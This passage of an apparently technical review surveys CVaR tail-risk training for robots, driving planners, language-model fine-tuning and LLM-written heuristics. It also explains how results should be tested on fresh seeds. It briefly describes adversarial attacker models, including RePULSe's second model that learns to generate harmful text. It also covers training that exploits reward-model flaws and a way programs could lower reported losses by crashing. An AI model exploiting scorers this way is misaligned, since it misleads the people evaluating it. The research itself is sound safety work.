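In *RACER*, Stachowicz and Levine (2024) trained a one-tenth-scale car directly on a rough outdoor course, where crashes waste time and can damage the car. Early in training, much of the danger comes from actions the car hasn't tried. RACER therefore trains several critics separately and pools their predictions before computing CVaR. These predictions tend to be similar for actions in the critics' training data and to differ for unfamiliar ones.

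Suppose four of five critics predict a certain return of 50 and the fifth predicts a 25% chance of a rollover. The pooled chance of a rollover is 5%, so CVaR at α = 0.1 is 25, as it was at the bend. Averaging the five critics' CVaRs would give 40. Stachowicz and Levine prove that the pooled value is never higher than this average, so the policy avoids unfamiliar actions as well as noisy ones. RACER also starts with a low speed limit, which it adjusts to maximise the same CVaR.

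On hardware, the car failed twice during training, compared with four times when trained with ordinary soft actor-critic (SAC). None of its failures happened above 2 metres per second, while two of the SAC failures did. Its final speed was higher, at 3.32 metres per second against 2.92 with SAC. The failure counts are very small, and the results include no measure of spread across training runs.

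The simulated results are stronger. On bumpy ground, averaged over five training seeds, RACER rolled over 100 times in 250,000 steps and SAC 363 times. RACER's final speed was 4.59 metres per second and SAC's was 4.23. Without its adjustable speed limit, RACER rolled over 152 times, so CVaR and the pooled critics probably account for most of the improvement. In a sweep of tail levels, α = 0.1 gave a higher speed and far fewer failures than α = 1, while levels of 0.05 and below made the car much slower. All these failures occurred during training, so the counts don't measure the finished policy's tail performance.

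### A driving planner trained against its own traffic model

Nie and colleagues started from Plan-R1, an existing planner for self-driving cars that generates motion as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model generates text. A matching traffic model predicts the other vehicles in the same way. Their method turns this traffic model into an attacker, in two stages:

1. Freeze the planner and train the traffic model to lower its score. The model picks one attacking vehicle in each scene and adds a second only if a classifier predicts that the pair will do more damage. Part of each attacker's reward is the amount by which the planner's score recovers when that vehicle drives normally again.
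2. Freeze the attacker and train the planner on each scene with normal traffic, with one attacker, and with the pair. CVaR of regret relative to the original planner sets the weights of the two attacks, and separate penalties discourage worse driving in normal traffic.

Suppose the classifier gives the pair a probability of 0.2, and the pair causes more regret than the single attacker. At α = 0.5, the tail contains all 0.2 of the pair's probability and 0.3 of the single attacker's, so the pair's weight is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, twice its probability. At α = 0.2 or below, the pair gets all the weight.

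The main tests used nuPlan, a driving simulator built on recorded traffic, and InterPlan, which focuses on difficult interactions. On nuPlan's hard scenes with non-reactive traffic, the new planner scored 80.05 and the original 77.45. On InterPlan's rare scenes, the score rose from 34.89 to 40.70, although a rule-based planner called PDM-Closed scored 45.93.

The ablation shows how much of the gain depends on the tail term. The first three columns are rewards in the planner's own simulated rollouts, and the last two are nuPlan scores.

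| Planner objective | Normal traffic | Under attack | Tail under attack | Hard scenes | Random scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.982 | 0.976 | 0.892 | 80.05 | 90.71 |
| Expected risk only | 0.982 | 0.968 | 0.864 | 76.80 | 90.60 |
| No CVaR | 0.982 | 0.967 | 0.850 | 77.40 | 90.55 |
| No penalty for worse normal driving | 0.979 | 0.976 | 0.895 | 80.20 | 88.60 |

Without CVaR, training against attacks did not improve on the original planner in hard scenes. The full method's lead of 2.65 points is more than six times its standard deviation of 0.40 across three training seeds. Scores on random scenes and rewards in normal traffic barely changed, so the tail term had almost no effect on average performance here.

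In hard scenes with normal simulated traffic, the complete method raised the planner's collision score from 89.2 to 93.4 (higher is safer), but lowered its progress score from 87.9 to 83.6 and its comfort score from 99.3 to 95.2. No real car has driven with this planner, and the attacks are only as realistic as the learned traffic model.

### Four-legged robots

Two projects trained four-legged robots with distributional critics. *Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion via Risk-Averse Policy Learning* (2023) optimised CVaR directly. *Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trained a single policy that takes a risk setting as an input, so an operator can adjust its caution without retraining. On a real ANYmal, an industrial inspection robot, this setting changed how the robot handled steps of different heights. The robot did not climb a large step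 under a cautious setting but attempted it under a risk-seeking one. The demonstration shows that the setting works, but the cautious setting reduced the risk of a fall by keeping the robot off the step, which did not improve its climbing.

Zeng and Dixit made a more direct comparison by training CVaR-constrained policies and ordinary PPO under the same randomisation. In simulation, they trained ten policies per tail level. With drifting sensor noise or delayed commands, the policies trained at α = 0.05 achieved nearly twice the CVaR and average return of PPO.

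The real robot's success rates on the ramp and on grass are weaker evidence than they appear. In 15 trials per policy on grass, the policy trained with α = 0.05 succeeded roughly 13 times and PPO roughly 8 times. If the two policies were equally reliable, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in nine. Some published rates, such as 70%, don't match any whole number of successes out of 15.

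The randomisation was also narrow, covering joint gain (22–27), joint damping and sensor noise, all on flat ground. PPO did best when the test widened the gain range to 10–50. The experiment therefore shows that a tail constraint can help with disturbances left out of training, but not that it adds much once training includes them.

Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion*, used much broader training conditions, with many kinds of terrain and randomised physical properties. Their method, PSC, leaves the policy's objective unchanged and uses CVaR to decide which conditions to practise:

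1. A critic predicts 32 quantiles of future safety cost at each step. The cost covers excessive tilt, legs folding close to the body, and thigh or shank contact (the shank is the lower leg).
2. The average of the two highest quantiles gives a CVaR at α of about 0.06, close to the target of 0.05.
3. Averaging these values over an episode gives the episode's score.
4. Training returns more often to terrain and random events with high scores, while still sampling some terrain uniformly.

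As with RoML's hard-task sampling, the policy trains on an altered distribution without importance weights, so it doesn't minimise CVaR under the original distribution.

Ovinnikov and colleagues, who work at the manufacturer of the ANYmal robot, ran two hardware tests. In the first, an ANYmal crossed a 25 cm high step 100 times for each of three training seeds per method. In the second, robots went up and down a staircase 50 times per policy. The baselines were the standard curriculum, which makes terrain harder as the robot improves, and a learning-progress curriculum, which favours conditions where returns are changing fastest.

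| Hardware result | Standard curriculum | Learning progress | PSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step crossings with a shank collision, per 100 | 25.7 | 29.0 | 10.7 |
| Foot scuffs on the step, per 100 crossings | 31.0 | 14.3 | 29.0 |
| Stair trials with a shank collision | 33 of 50 | not tested | 0 of 50 |
| Completed stair trials | 49 of 50 | not tested | 50 of 50 |

PSC had the fewest shank collisions on the step with every training seed, and it climbed the stairs almost as fast as the baseline. This is the strongest hardware result for any method that uses CVaR in training, but it depends on how the cost is defined. The cost included shank contact but not foot contact, and on the step PSC scuffed its feet twice as often as the learning-progress policy.

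Neither baseline in the hardware tests used safety predictions, so the tests don't show that CVaR caused the improvement. A fairer comparison would keep the critic but rank conditions by its average prediction instead of by CVaR. Ovinnikov and colleagues made that comparison only in simulation, where the CVaR version succeeded in 93.1% of episodes and the average version in 90.4%. CVaR was better on five of six training seeds, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.4 to 5.8 percentage points. They conclude that results vary too much between seeds to attribute the improvement to CVaR alone.

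### Drones and robot arms

There is much less hardware evidence for CVaR training on drones and robot arms, where recent work handles risk in other ways. *Anticipatory Risk-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Safe Flight Through Dynamic Clutter* (2026) trained a policy in simulation to avoid moving obstacles, then used it to fly a real quadrotor without further training. Its network learns to predict a map of future collision risk, based on how close each obstacle will come, and uses this map to guide the flight. The method improved safety margins over existing methods, but its risk signal comes from geometry rather than from the tail of a return distribution.

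*GzDRL* (2026) applies ordinary randomisation to a simulated quadrotor that balances a pendulum, varying mass, inertia and motor response by up to 10% during training. Compared with training on fixed parameters, this raised the average reward over 1,000 randomised test episodes from 440 to 643 and the standard deviation from 176 to 232. The worst episodes may have improved despite the wider spread. If the rewards were normally distributed, the average over the worst tenth would have risen from about 130 to 235, but the paper doesn't report that average.

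For robot arms, *Task Convergent Flow Matching for Generative Robotics* (2026) uses CVaR to evaluate policies that generate short sequences of movements. It measures each run's largest setback on a progress score and compares training objectives on the same 400 starting conditions. On a stacking task, an objective that also constrains the middle of each sequence reduced the average setback in the worst 10% of runs by 5.7 points, with no significant change in the success rate. On a two-nut assembly task, no objective clearly changed the worst setbacks. The stacking result shows that changing what a policy learns within a movement can improve its worst runs without giving bad runs more weight.

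### What a tail objective adds to broad randomisation

Training on the average over randomised simulators has a much longer record on hardware. In *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, He and Xu (2026) survey cases including a quadrotor, a robot hand that manipulated a Rubik's Cube, and walking robots. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same average objective to vehicle powertrains. These successes show that a robot doesn't need a tail objective to work outside the simulator. They provide less evidence about rare failures, which can barely show up in an average or a short demonstration.

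Broad randomisation includes hard conditions in training, but optimising the average can still sacrifice performance in them for small gains elsewhere. The clearest example is *EPOpt*'s hopper. Four physical parameters varied in training at both α = 0.1 and α = 1, but the hopper fell much less often after training at α = 0.1, with slightly lower average return. The driving planner's ablation also favours CVaR, while the comparison of curricula for ANYmal is inconclusive. All three comparisons were in simulation. None of the hardware tests described here used broad randomisation and several training seeds while varying only the tail objective.

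He and Xu expect a tail objective to help when the deployment conditions are unknown and failure has serious consequences, and to reduce performance needlessly otherwise. A tail objective also can't compensate for a simulator that leaves out an important effect. In one early project they describe, randomising the physics wasn't enough for a four-legged robot to walk on hardware, and the researchers first had to improve the motor model. Giving more weight to the worst simulated runs wouldn't have supplied the missing motor behaviour.

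*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) points out that averages can be especially misleading for safety limits. A policy can meet a safety limit on average across simulators, yet far exceed it on a real robot that behaves like the worst of them. Limiting CVaR across the simulators is one remedy.

A different method, by As and colleagues, simulates the same action at each step under several sets of physical parameters and adds a penalty to the cost when the predicted next states differ. The resulting policies met their safety limits on two real robotic platforms without any training on hardware. This penalty can discourage an action even when every simulator predicts a safe outcome, whereas CVaR responds only to bad outcomes that occur in the simulated runs. The penalty may be more useful when the simulators could all be wrong in the same place, but it also leads the policy to avoid some safe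 actions.

The benefit of a tail objective probably also depends on whether the policy can identify the conditions it is operating in. He and Xu describe rapid motor adaptation, which infers properties of the robot's surroundings from its recent motion and adjusts within a fraction of a second. A hopper that could detect a heavy torso this quickly could use different gaits for heavy and light torsos. It would no longer have to give up speed with a light torso to stay upright with a heavy one, so training on the average and training on the tail should produce more similar policies. The policies would still differ where the first mistake causes the failure, before the robot has had time to adapt.

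## Results on language models and the programs they write

A language model is also a policy. Its observation is the text so far, and its action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. A run is one complete response to a prompt. The prompt is random but stays fixed during a run, like the hopper's torso mass, and some prompts make a bad response much more likely. The rest of the randomness comes from sampling each token from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce a good response in one run and a bad one in the next.

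When a language model writes a program, the program is the policy, and the seed determines the workload it must handle, such as a stream of requests to a data centre. For an agent that calls tools, the seed would also have to determine what the tools return.

For a language model, a designer can again take CVaR over all responses or within each prompt. Suppose half of all prompts are hostile and lead to losses of 6 or 8 with equal chance, while the rest are ordinary and lead to losses of 0 or 4 with equal chance. At α = 0.5, the worst half of all responses are those to hostile prompts, so CVaR over all responses is 7. CVaR within each prompt is 8 for hostile prompts and 4 for ordinary ones, an average of 6. Only taking CVaR within each prompt gives any weight to bad responses to ordinary prompts.

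### Fine-tuning on the worst responses

A reward model is a network that predicts how highly people would rate a response. It usually learns this from pairs of responses that people have compared. Fine-tuning with a reward model uses reinforcement learning to raise the average predicted rating of the language model's responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, changed this procedure to focus on the tail. Each update has four steps:

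1. Draw a batch of prompts and generate one response to each.
2. Score every response with the reward model.
3. Keep the responses with the lowest scores and discard the rest.
4. Update the language model on the remaining responses with PPO.

Early updates use the whole batch, and the share used then falls steadily to α, as in CeSoR. Training starts with a model fine-tuned on positive text so that it produces some good responses from the beginning. Step 3 ranks responses to different prompts together, so responses to hostile prompts tend to dominate the tail. As in *EPOpt*, the baseline is computed from the selected runs, so the update doesn't follow the exact CVaR gradient.

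The main experiments used GPT-2, a small model with 117 million parameters. One task was to complete film reviews so that they were positive. Two others were to complete text from online comments (Jigsaw) and web pages (RealToxicityPrompts) without being toxic. In the table, higher scores are better, but lower perplexity is better because perplexity rises as the model assigns less probability to a fixed sample of ordinary text.

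| Model | Film sentiment | Perplexity on reviews | Jigsaw | RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | −2.61 | 44.0 | 0.35 | 1.66 |
| Fine-tuned on positive text | −2.47 | 39.6 | 0.53 | 1.15 |
| Fine-tuned on average reward | −1.16 | 44.3 | 1.69 | 2.56 |
| Fine-tuned on the tail | −0.44 | 47.4 | 2.06 | 2.83 |

Tail training scored best on all three tasks, with a small loss of fluency. The gains on the toxicity tasks are several times the standard deviation across three training seeds. The gain of 0.72 on sentiment is less certain because the standard deviations are 0.37 and 0.51.

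These scores average the responses to the most negative or toxic prompts, a group that doesn't depend on how the model responds, so they are not CVaRs. A model that usually handles these prompts well but occasionally responds terribly could still get a high score. The results show that tail training helped on hard prompts, but not how bad the worst responses were.

When Chaudhary and colleagues reduced α from 0.4 to 0.2, the average sentiment score over 5,000 test prompts rose from 1.57 to 1.76, while perplexity worsened from 46.3 to 48.6. On GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, tail training raised the sentiment score on hard prompts from −1.51 to −1.11, but this comparison used only one training seed.

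### Choosing the tail level after training

A model fine-tuned this way has a fixed α, but a medical service may need more caution than a creative-writing tool. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained one model that takes α as an input. It has five sets of small adjustments to its attention weights, which the network uses to relate tokens to one another. A small extra network sets the mix of the five for a given α. These additions add about 1% to the number of weights and 8% to the training time.

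For each prompt, training draws a new α and generates several responses, from which it estimates the prompt's CVaR. It uses Rockafellar and Uryasev's function, and another network predicts the threshold t for each prompt and α. When Liu and colleagues trained separate models at fixed values of α, this method did better in most cases than keeping only the lowest-scoring responses.

Most of their experiments used Pythia-70M, a very small model. They trained at levels of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and tested at the levels in between. The table gives the CVaR of the score at two of those levels, for a task that measures harmlessness and for the film reviews. The first three rows show results for models trained with the method of Chaudhary and colleagues.

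| Model | Harmlessness, α = 0.2 | Harmlessness, α = 0.8 | Sentiment, α = 0.2 | Sentiment, α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Trained at α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Trained at the tested level | 8.58 | 9.21 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Adjustable model | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

The adjustable model nearly matched models trained separately for each α. On harmlessness, however, the model trained at α = 0.1 also nearly matched them, even when the test covered the worst 80% of responses. A designer who cared only about this score could train a single model at a low α. But the score doesn't measure helpfulness, which extra caution is most likely to reduce. Sentiment shows more of a trade-off, but the gap of 0.12 at α = 0.8 is smaller than the standard deviations across five training seeds, which are 0.20 or more.

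Liu and colleagues describe choosing α as an unsolved problem for CVaR in general, and they found no standard procedure in other fields either. Regulation sometimes sets the level, and otherwise analysts usually try several values. Liu and colleagues also warn that a user could raise α to make a model less cautious, and they recommend that high-stakes services allow only values within a tested range.

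### Constraining the distribution of harm

Safe RLHF, a standard method, trains a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm, then maximises the average reward while limiting the average cost. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the limit on average cost with a comparison between the whole cost distributions of the new model and a reference model.

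The comparison comes from first-order stochastic dominance. The new model's costs are stochastically smaller if its median cost is no higher than the reference's, its 90th percentile is no higher, and so on for every quantile. Few pairs of models meet this condition exactly, so the method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), requires a minimum amount of improvement:

$$\int_0^1 w(u)\,\max\big(q_{\mathrm{ref}}(u)-q_\theta(u),\,0\big)\,du\ \ge\ \kappa .$$

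Here q_ref and q_θ are the cost quantiles of the reference and the new model, and w is the weight on each quantile. Equal weights cover the whole distribution. Setting w to 1/α for the worst fraction α of costs and to zero elsewhere restricts the constraint to the costs that CVaR averages. Other choices of w increase gradually towards the worst costs.

The integral counts improvements but ignores quantiles that get worse. Suppose the reference model's responses have a cost of 0 or 10 with equal probability, and the new model's have a cost of −20 or 20, also with equal probability. With equal weights, the improvement is 0.5 × 20 = 10, which meets the requirement for κ = 10 even though the worst half of responses has become more harmful. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the corresponding risk measure falls by at least κ if no weighted quantile gets worse, and report that any worsening typically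 shrinks towards zero during training.

The RAD experiments fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, with three training seeds per method. The cost model rated 55% of the reference model's responses as safe. Safe RLHF raised this to 93% and RAD with CVaR weights to 97%. Versions of RAD with gradually increasing weights reached 94% to 96%. The paper describes RAD as consistently safer, but two versions scored below Safe RLHF. The version with equal weights averaged 92%, and the version that targeted a single quantile averaged 88%, with a standard deviation of 10 points.

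The CVaR version lowered costs in the tail compared with Safe RLHF, but it raised the average cost and won fewer comparisons on helpfulness. Three of the versions with gradually increasing weights were about as helpful as Safe RLHF and still gave slightly more responses that were safe, so a designer can improve the tail without ignoring everything outside it.

### Finding responses too rare to sample

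As fine-tuning makes bad responses rarer, training has fewer chances to correct them. A batch of 1,000 responses will usually not include a failure that happens once in a million. CeSoR makes rare, hard conditions more common in training, but a fixed prompt has no conditions to vary, because the failure is in the response.

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, trained a second language model to produce the failures. Their method, RePULSe, samples responses in proportion to

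$$p_\theta(s)\,e^{-\beta r(s)},$$

where p_θ(s) is the probability that the main model gives response s, r(s) is its reward, and β sets how strongly low rewards count. Suppose three responses have probabilities of 0.9, 0.099 and 0.001 and rewards of 2, 0 and −5. With β = 1, the third response makes up 40% of the new distribution, although the main model gives it only once in 1,000 attempts.

Nobody can sample from this distribution directly, so the second model learns to approximate it, and importance weights correct some of the remaining error. Each update raises the main model's average reward on its own responses and lowers the probability of the bad responses that the second model found. Both models continue to change, so the second one keeps searching for failures that the main model might still produce.

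RePULSe is related to CVaR training but has a different objective. It lowers the log-probability of every response drawn from the target distribution equally, whereas the CVaR gradient penalises the worst responses in the tail most. Zhao and colleagues also tried a target that kept only responses below a reward threshold, which is closer to CVaR, but it did worse in limited tests.

The first test of RePULSe used a single prompt with responses of at most two tokens, short enough to calculate the exact probability of a swear word. Standard methods lowered this probability quickly but then made little further progress. RePULSe kept lowering it and reached a far lower probability with almost the same average reward.

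Two larger tests used models with 135 million and one billion parameters and 20,000 prompts, some of them adversarial. RePULSe needs about twice as many samples per update, so it made half as many updates as the other methods. It still gave a better trade-off between average return and the probability of a very low reward, especially where that probability was small. Zhao and colleagues reached similar conclusions when they measured CVaR instead.

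In the RePULSe experiments, a strong penalty kept the models close to their starting point, which let training nearly converge. With a weaker penalty, standard methods that made twice as many updates did much better than RePULSe. RePULSe's second model is also a risk, because it learns to produce harmful text and someone could steal or misuse it.

### Mistakes in the reward model

These methods all depend on an automatic score that combines a response's actual quality with the reward model's error, so selecting the worst scores also selects for large errors. Suppose actual losses and errors are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. At α = 0.1, the responses in the tail have an average scored loss of 2.5 but an average actual loss of only 1.2. If large errors are more common than large actual losses, a smaller α makes the problem worse. Much of the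 training would then be on harmless responses that the reward model scored incorrectly. Harmful responses that the reward model scores as safe never enter the tail.

A sentiment score can reward a review that makes no sense, as one sample response published by Chaudhary and colleagues shows. The prompt is a review that calls a film awful and its plot stupid. The tail-trained model continues the review by praising the acting as fantastic and promising to watch the film over and over again. The score rises from −2.99 for the prompt to 0.69 for the continuation.

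Zhao and colleagues inspected responses by hand before choosing a reward threshold for bad ones. For their two reward models, most responses below the threshold were egregiously bad, although it missed some bad responses. Nonsense and irrelevant text typically had low rewards that were still above the threshold, so a larger α might have included more false alarms.

A second judge can show whether an improvement depends on the model used in training. Chittepu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to compare responses to HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. The CVaR version of RAD was less harmful than Safe RLHF on 29% of prompts, tied on 46% and was more harmful on 25%. That difference is smaller than the variation between training seeds. A version whose weights increased gradually towards the tail was less harmful than Safe RLHF on 30% of prompts and more harmful on 21%.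 Both the prompts and the judge changed, so it isn't possible to tell from this test why the CVaR version's advantage was smaller than on the original score.

Liu and colleagues also used a separate language model as a judge. It rated their adjustable model about as safe as models trained for each level and far safer than the original model. The comparison didn't include a model fine-tuned on average reward, so it doesn't show whether tail training keeps its advantage under a different judge. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that training may exploit the reward model's flaws. For future work, they propose a more direct test, in which people would score several responses to each prompt and researchers would average the worst scores.

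### A tail objective for reasoning

Errors of this kind matter less when a rule can check the answer, as in mathematics. *RiskPO* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applied a tail objective to such problems. It aimed to improve reasoning and exploration, so its results aren't evidence about safety.

The standard method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), generates several answers to a question and compares each one's score with the group's average. If every answer is wrong, the scores are equal and the model learns nothing from the question. The CVaR gradient similarly vanishes when the worst runs tie. RiskPO groups five questions into a bundle and uses the number of correct answers as the score, so ties are less common. It gives extra weight to bundles in the worst 20% and normal weight to those between the 20th and 80th percentiles, and it excludes the best 20% from the objective.

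With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, RiskPO averaged 46.7% on six sets of hard mathematics problems, compared with 40.4% for GRPO and 43.9% for DAPO, the best alternative. The largest gain over DAPO was on the 2024 AIME, a 30-problem competition, where the score rose from 26.6% to 33.3%, equivalent to two more correct answers. On easier mathematics and on code and geometry tasks, the average gains over DAPO were about half a percentage point.

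GRPO also tends to narrow a model's range of answers early in training. RiskPO kept the answers more varied throughout training, and its lead over GRPO grew when each model had up to 16 attempts at a problem. In one ablation, bundling mattered as much as the risk weighting. Without bundles, average accuracy on the easier mathematics tasks fell from 68.3% to 65.8%.

### Programs that must beat an existing rule

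Language models also write heuristics, which are programs that find good but not necessarily optimal solutions to problems such as scheduling. A search system prompts the model for a program, runs it on sample workloads and uses its score to guide the next attempt. The search needs CVaR only to rank programs, so it does not need a gradient.

*Robustness Starts with the Objective* (Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues, 2026) presents TAILOR, a system that compares each new program with the rule already in use. TAILOR runs both on the same workload and computes Δ, the new program's cost minus the old rule's. Δ is a form of regret measured against the old rule, and TAILOR minimises its CVaR at α = 0.05.

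In one case study, a program must accept or reject each request to a graphics processor (GPU) before seeing the next. The goal is to fill a fixed capacity with valuable requests, whereas the old rule accepts them in order of arrival. Claude Opus 5 wrote the programs in five searches per objective, and Karimi and colleagues tested them on later days of real traffic from Microsoft's Azure cloud service.

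| What the search optimised | Average improvement | Streams worse than the old rule | Average over the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 29.8% | 7.5% | 9.2% worse |
| Mean difference, with harder streams added | 39.0% | 10.4% | 12.2% worse |
| 95th percentile of differences | 12.3% | 0.2% | 4.1% better |
| 99th percentile of differences | 8.7% | under 0.01% | 4.6% better |
| CVaR of differences | 12.3% | under 0.01% | 6.0% better |
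| Rule designed by people | 6.2% | 0% | 2.4% better |

The mean-optimised programs rejected low-value requests to save room for better ones. This worked on long streams, but short streams ended with capacity unused. Adding harder streams to training didn't help, because the search still averaged over streams, so gains on some could outweigh losses on others. The programs optimised for CVaR limited how many requests they rejected early.

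That caution reduced the average improvement from 29.8% to 12.3%, so an operator who cares only about total value would prefer the mean-optimised programs. The other two case studies had no such trade-off. When packing virtual machines onto servers, CVaR programs had a 14% larger average improvement than mean-optimised ones and a 25% larger improvement in the tail. When choosing server locations, CVaR programs had an average improvement of 7.8%, compared with 4.7% for mean-optimised ones. A perfect search for the best mean would have done at least as well on the mean as the CVaR programs, so the tail objective probably helped the search itself, perhaps by reducing overfitting to the training workloads.

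### What the certificate guarantees

An operator would like to know how far each program is from the best possible solution, but finding that solution is often impractical. TAILOR avoids the need for it. Let H be the old rule's cost, H′ the new program's and O the unknown optimum. Then H′ − O is the sum of H − O and Δ, and subadditivity gives

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(H'-O)-\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(H-O)\ \le\ \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\Delta).$$

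If the CVaR of Δ is −3, the average of the new program's worst gaps to the optimum is at least 3 lower than the old rule's. Its average gap over all cases is also at least 3 lower, because the mean of Δ can't exceed its CVaR. A percentile of Δ gives no such guarantee, because VaR isn't subadditive.

The inequality holds for the true distribution of workloads, while a test covers only a sample. TAILOR therefore runs the finished program on about 28,000 new workloads and computes an upper bound on the true CVaR:

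$$U=\frac{(\alpha-\varepsilon)\,\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_{\alpha-\varepsilon}(\Delta)+\varepsilon M}{\alpha},\qquad \varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The hat marks an estimate from the sample, n is the number of workloads, and δ = 0.01 gives 99% confidence. M is the largest amount by which the new program could do worse than the old rule. The bound assumes that a share ε of all workloads could be this bad without appearing in the sample. The program passes if U is below zero.

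With 28,000 workloads, ε is about 0.009, so at α = 0.05 the worst possible result M has a weight of 18%. If the observed part of the tail improves by 6% on average, the program passes only if it can never do more than about 27% worse than the old rule. Karimi and colleagues derive M by hand from each program and its constraints. This is difficult and can make the bound very conservative.

A certificate is impossible if the old rule is already optimal on more than 5% of workloads. No program can improve on it there, so the worst 5% of differences can't be negative. A quick check ruled out one scheduling benchmark because the old rule was provably optimal on 35.5% of workloads.

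Across the other seven benchmarks, 24 of 35 searches produced a passing program. All five searches passed on GPU admission, virtual machine packing and one other packing problem. None passed on an online packing problem with two resources, even though the quick check hadn't ruled it out. The model's ability also mattered, since none of 150 searches with the older GPT-4o-mini produced a passing program.

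The certificate covers only solution quality, and only on the workload distribution used in the test. Many of the programs for choosing server locations met their time limit in training but exceeded it on new workloads.

### Ranking programs by their own losses

In *CVaR-RMD*, Cui and Niu (2026) tested a simpler change, ranking programs by the CVaR of their own losses rather than of their differences from an old rule. GPT-4o revised the best programs over 40 rounds, producing 640 programs per search. Each seed set the problem instance, its size and any randomness in the program. They compared 15 of these searches with 15 otherwise identical ones that ranked programs by mean loss.

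| Task | Mean loss, ranked by mean | Mean loss, ranked by CVaR | CVaR, ranked by mean | CVaR, ranked by CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin packing | 6.56 | 6.31 | 9.88 | 9.29 |
| Vehicle routing | 7.20 | 7.08 | 11.04 | 10.41 |
| Factory scheduling | 5.95 | 5.96 | 9.26 | 8.81 |

At α = 0.1, ranking by CVaR lowered the tail loss by 4.9% to 6.0% on new instances, and the mean loss was lower or about the same. On instances larger than those used in the search, the tail loss was 7.8% lower, and the failure rate, which includes crashes, timeouts and invalid solutions, fell from 3.5% to 2.0%. On three public benchmark collections, the tail loss was 6.3% to 9.0% lower.

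During the search, a failure counts as a loss of 25. The largest losses reported in the tests average below 19, so those averages apparently exclude failed runs. A program could then lower its reported tail losses by crashing on hard instances. The lower failure rate is therefore an important part of the result.

Ranking programs by their single worst loss worked almost as well as ranking them by CVaR. Averaged over the three tasks, the tail loss was 9.50 with CVaR, 9.62 with the single worst loss and 10.03 with the mean. Most of the benefit therefore came from emphasising bad results in some way, rather than from CVaR in particular. When GPT-4o was not shown a summary of each program's worst cases, the tail loss rose to 9.81.

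The number of tests per program mattered even more. Each round used 64 instances, which leaves about six in the tail at α = 0.1. The full method therefore pooled results over several rounds until its best programs had been tested on at least 512 instances. Without pooling, the tail loss was 10.22, worse than the 10.06 in the ablation that ranked programs by the mean but kept the pooled results.

### Agents that call tools

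An agent that books travel or edits files can encounter a failed search, an outdated web page or an error message halfway through a task. In separate studies, Chaudhary, Liu, Chittepu, Zhao, Ren and their colleagues all trained on single responses, where only the text changes after each step. Karimi and colleagues applied CVaR to programs written by coding agents, but didn't train the agents. None of these experiments is direct evidence that CVaR training makes a tool-using agent more reliable.

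The results on robots and programs suggest some likely difficulties with agents. Agent runs are long and expensive, so a small α would leave very few runs in each tail. A tool that is unavailable on some seeds would have the same effect as the hopper's dead motor. Scoring regret against an existing agent would help only if the seed can reproduce the same tool outputs when the two agents make different calls.

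## Checking on fresh seeds whether the tail has improved

Tail training can lower CVaR on the seeds it used without making bad runs any rarer elsewhere. A test that can tell the difference compares the new policy with the one it would replace:

1. Freeze both policies, including any filter, speed limit or other setting that affects their behaviour.
2. Draw fresh seeds, meaning perturbation seeds used in neither training nor model selection.
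3. Run both policies on the same seeds.
4. For each policy, report the mean loss, CVaR at several tail levels (such as 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05), the failure rate and the worst run.
5. Give a confidence interval for each CVaR and for the difference between the two.
6. Repeat with policies from several training seeds, and report each policy separately.
7. Repeat with a changed perturbation generator.

Mean performance helps identify a policy that is safe only because it has stopped doing the task. Several tail levels are needed because which of two policies ranks higher can depend on α. The worst run is too noisy to rank policies, but an engineer can replay its seed to find out what went wrong. If the team adjusts the policy after seeing the results, the next test needs new seeds.

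### Why the training seeds look too good

Suppose a team saves ten versions of a policy during training. Each version fails on its own random 1% of seeds, a failure loses 100, and every other run loses 0. The true CVaR at α = 0.1 is then 0.01 × 100/0.1 = 10 for all ten versions. On a set of 100 seeds, each version has a 37% chance of showing no failures, and there is a 99% chance that at least one of the ten shows none. The team picks a version with no failures and reports a CVaR of 0, although that version is no better than the others.

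Gradient training on a fixed set of seeds has the same effect, the simulation optimisation bias described earlier. Redrawing the seeds at every update reduces this bias, but choosing the best saved version by its score brings it back.

Testing the chosen policy on fresh seeds removes the need to correct for selection. Without fresh seeds, a team can still make the correction if it chose from a short list of candidates. Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, give an error bound that grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. At 95% confidence, choosing among 100 fixed policies takes about twice as many seeds as checking one. Training a neural network doesn't involve choosing from a fixed list, so the bound has to depend on some measure of how flexible the network is. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional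 Value at Risk* (2020) derives such a bound for learners that minimise CVaR on a sample.

### How easily a test misses rare failures

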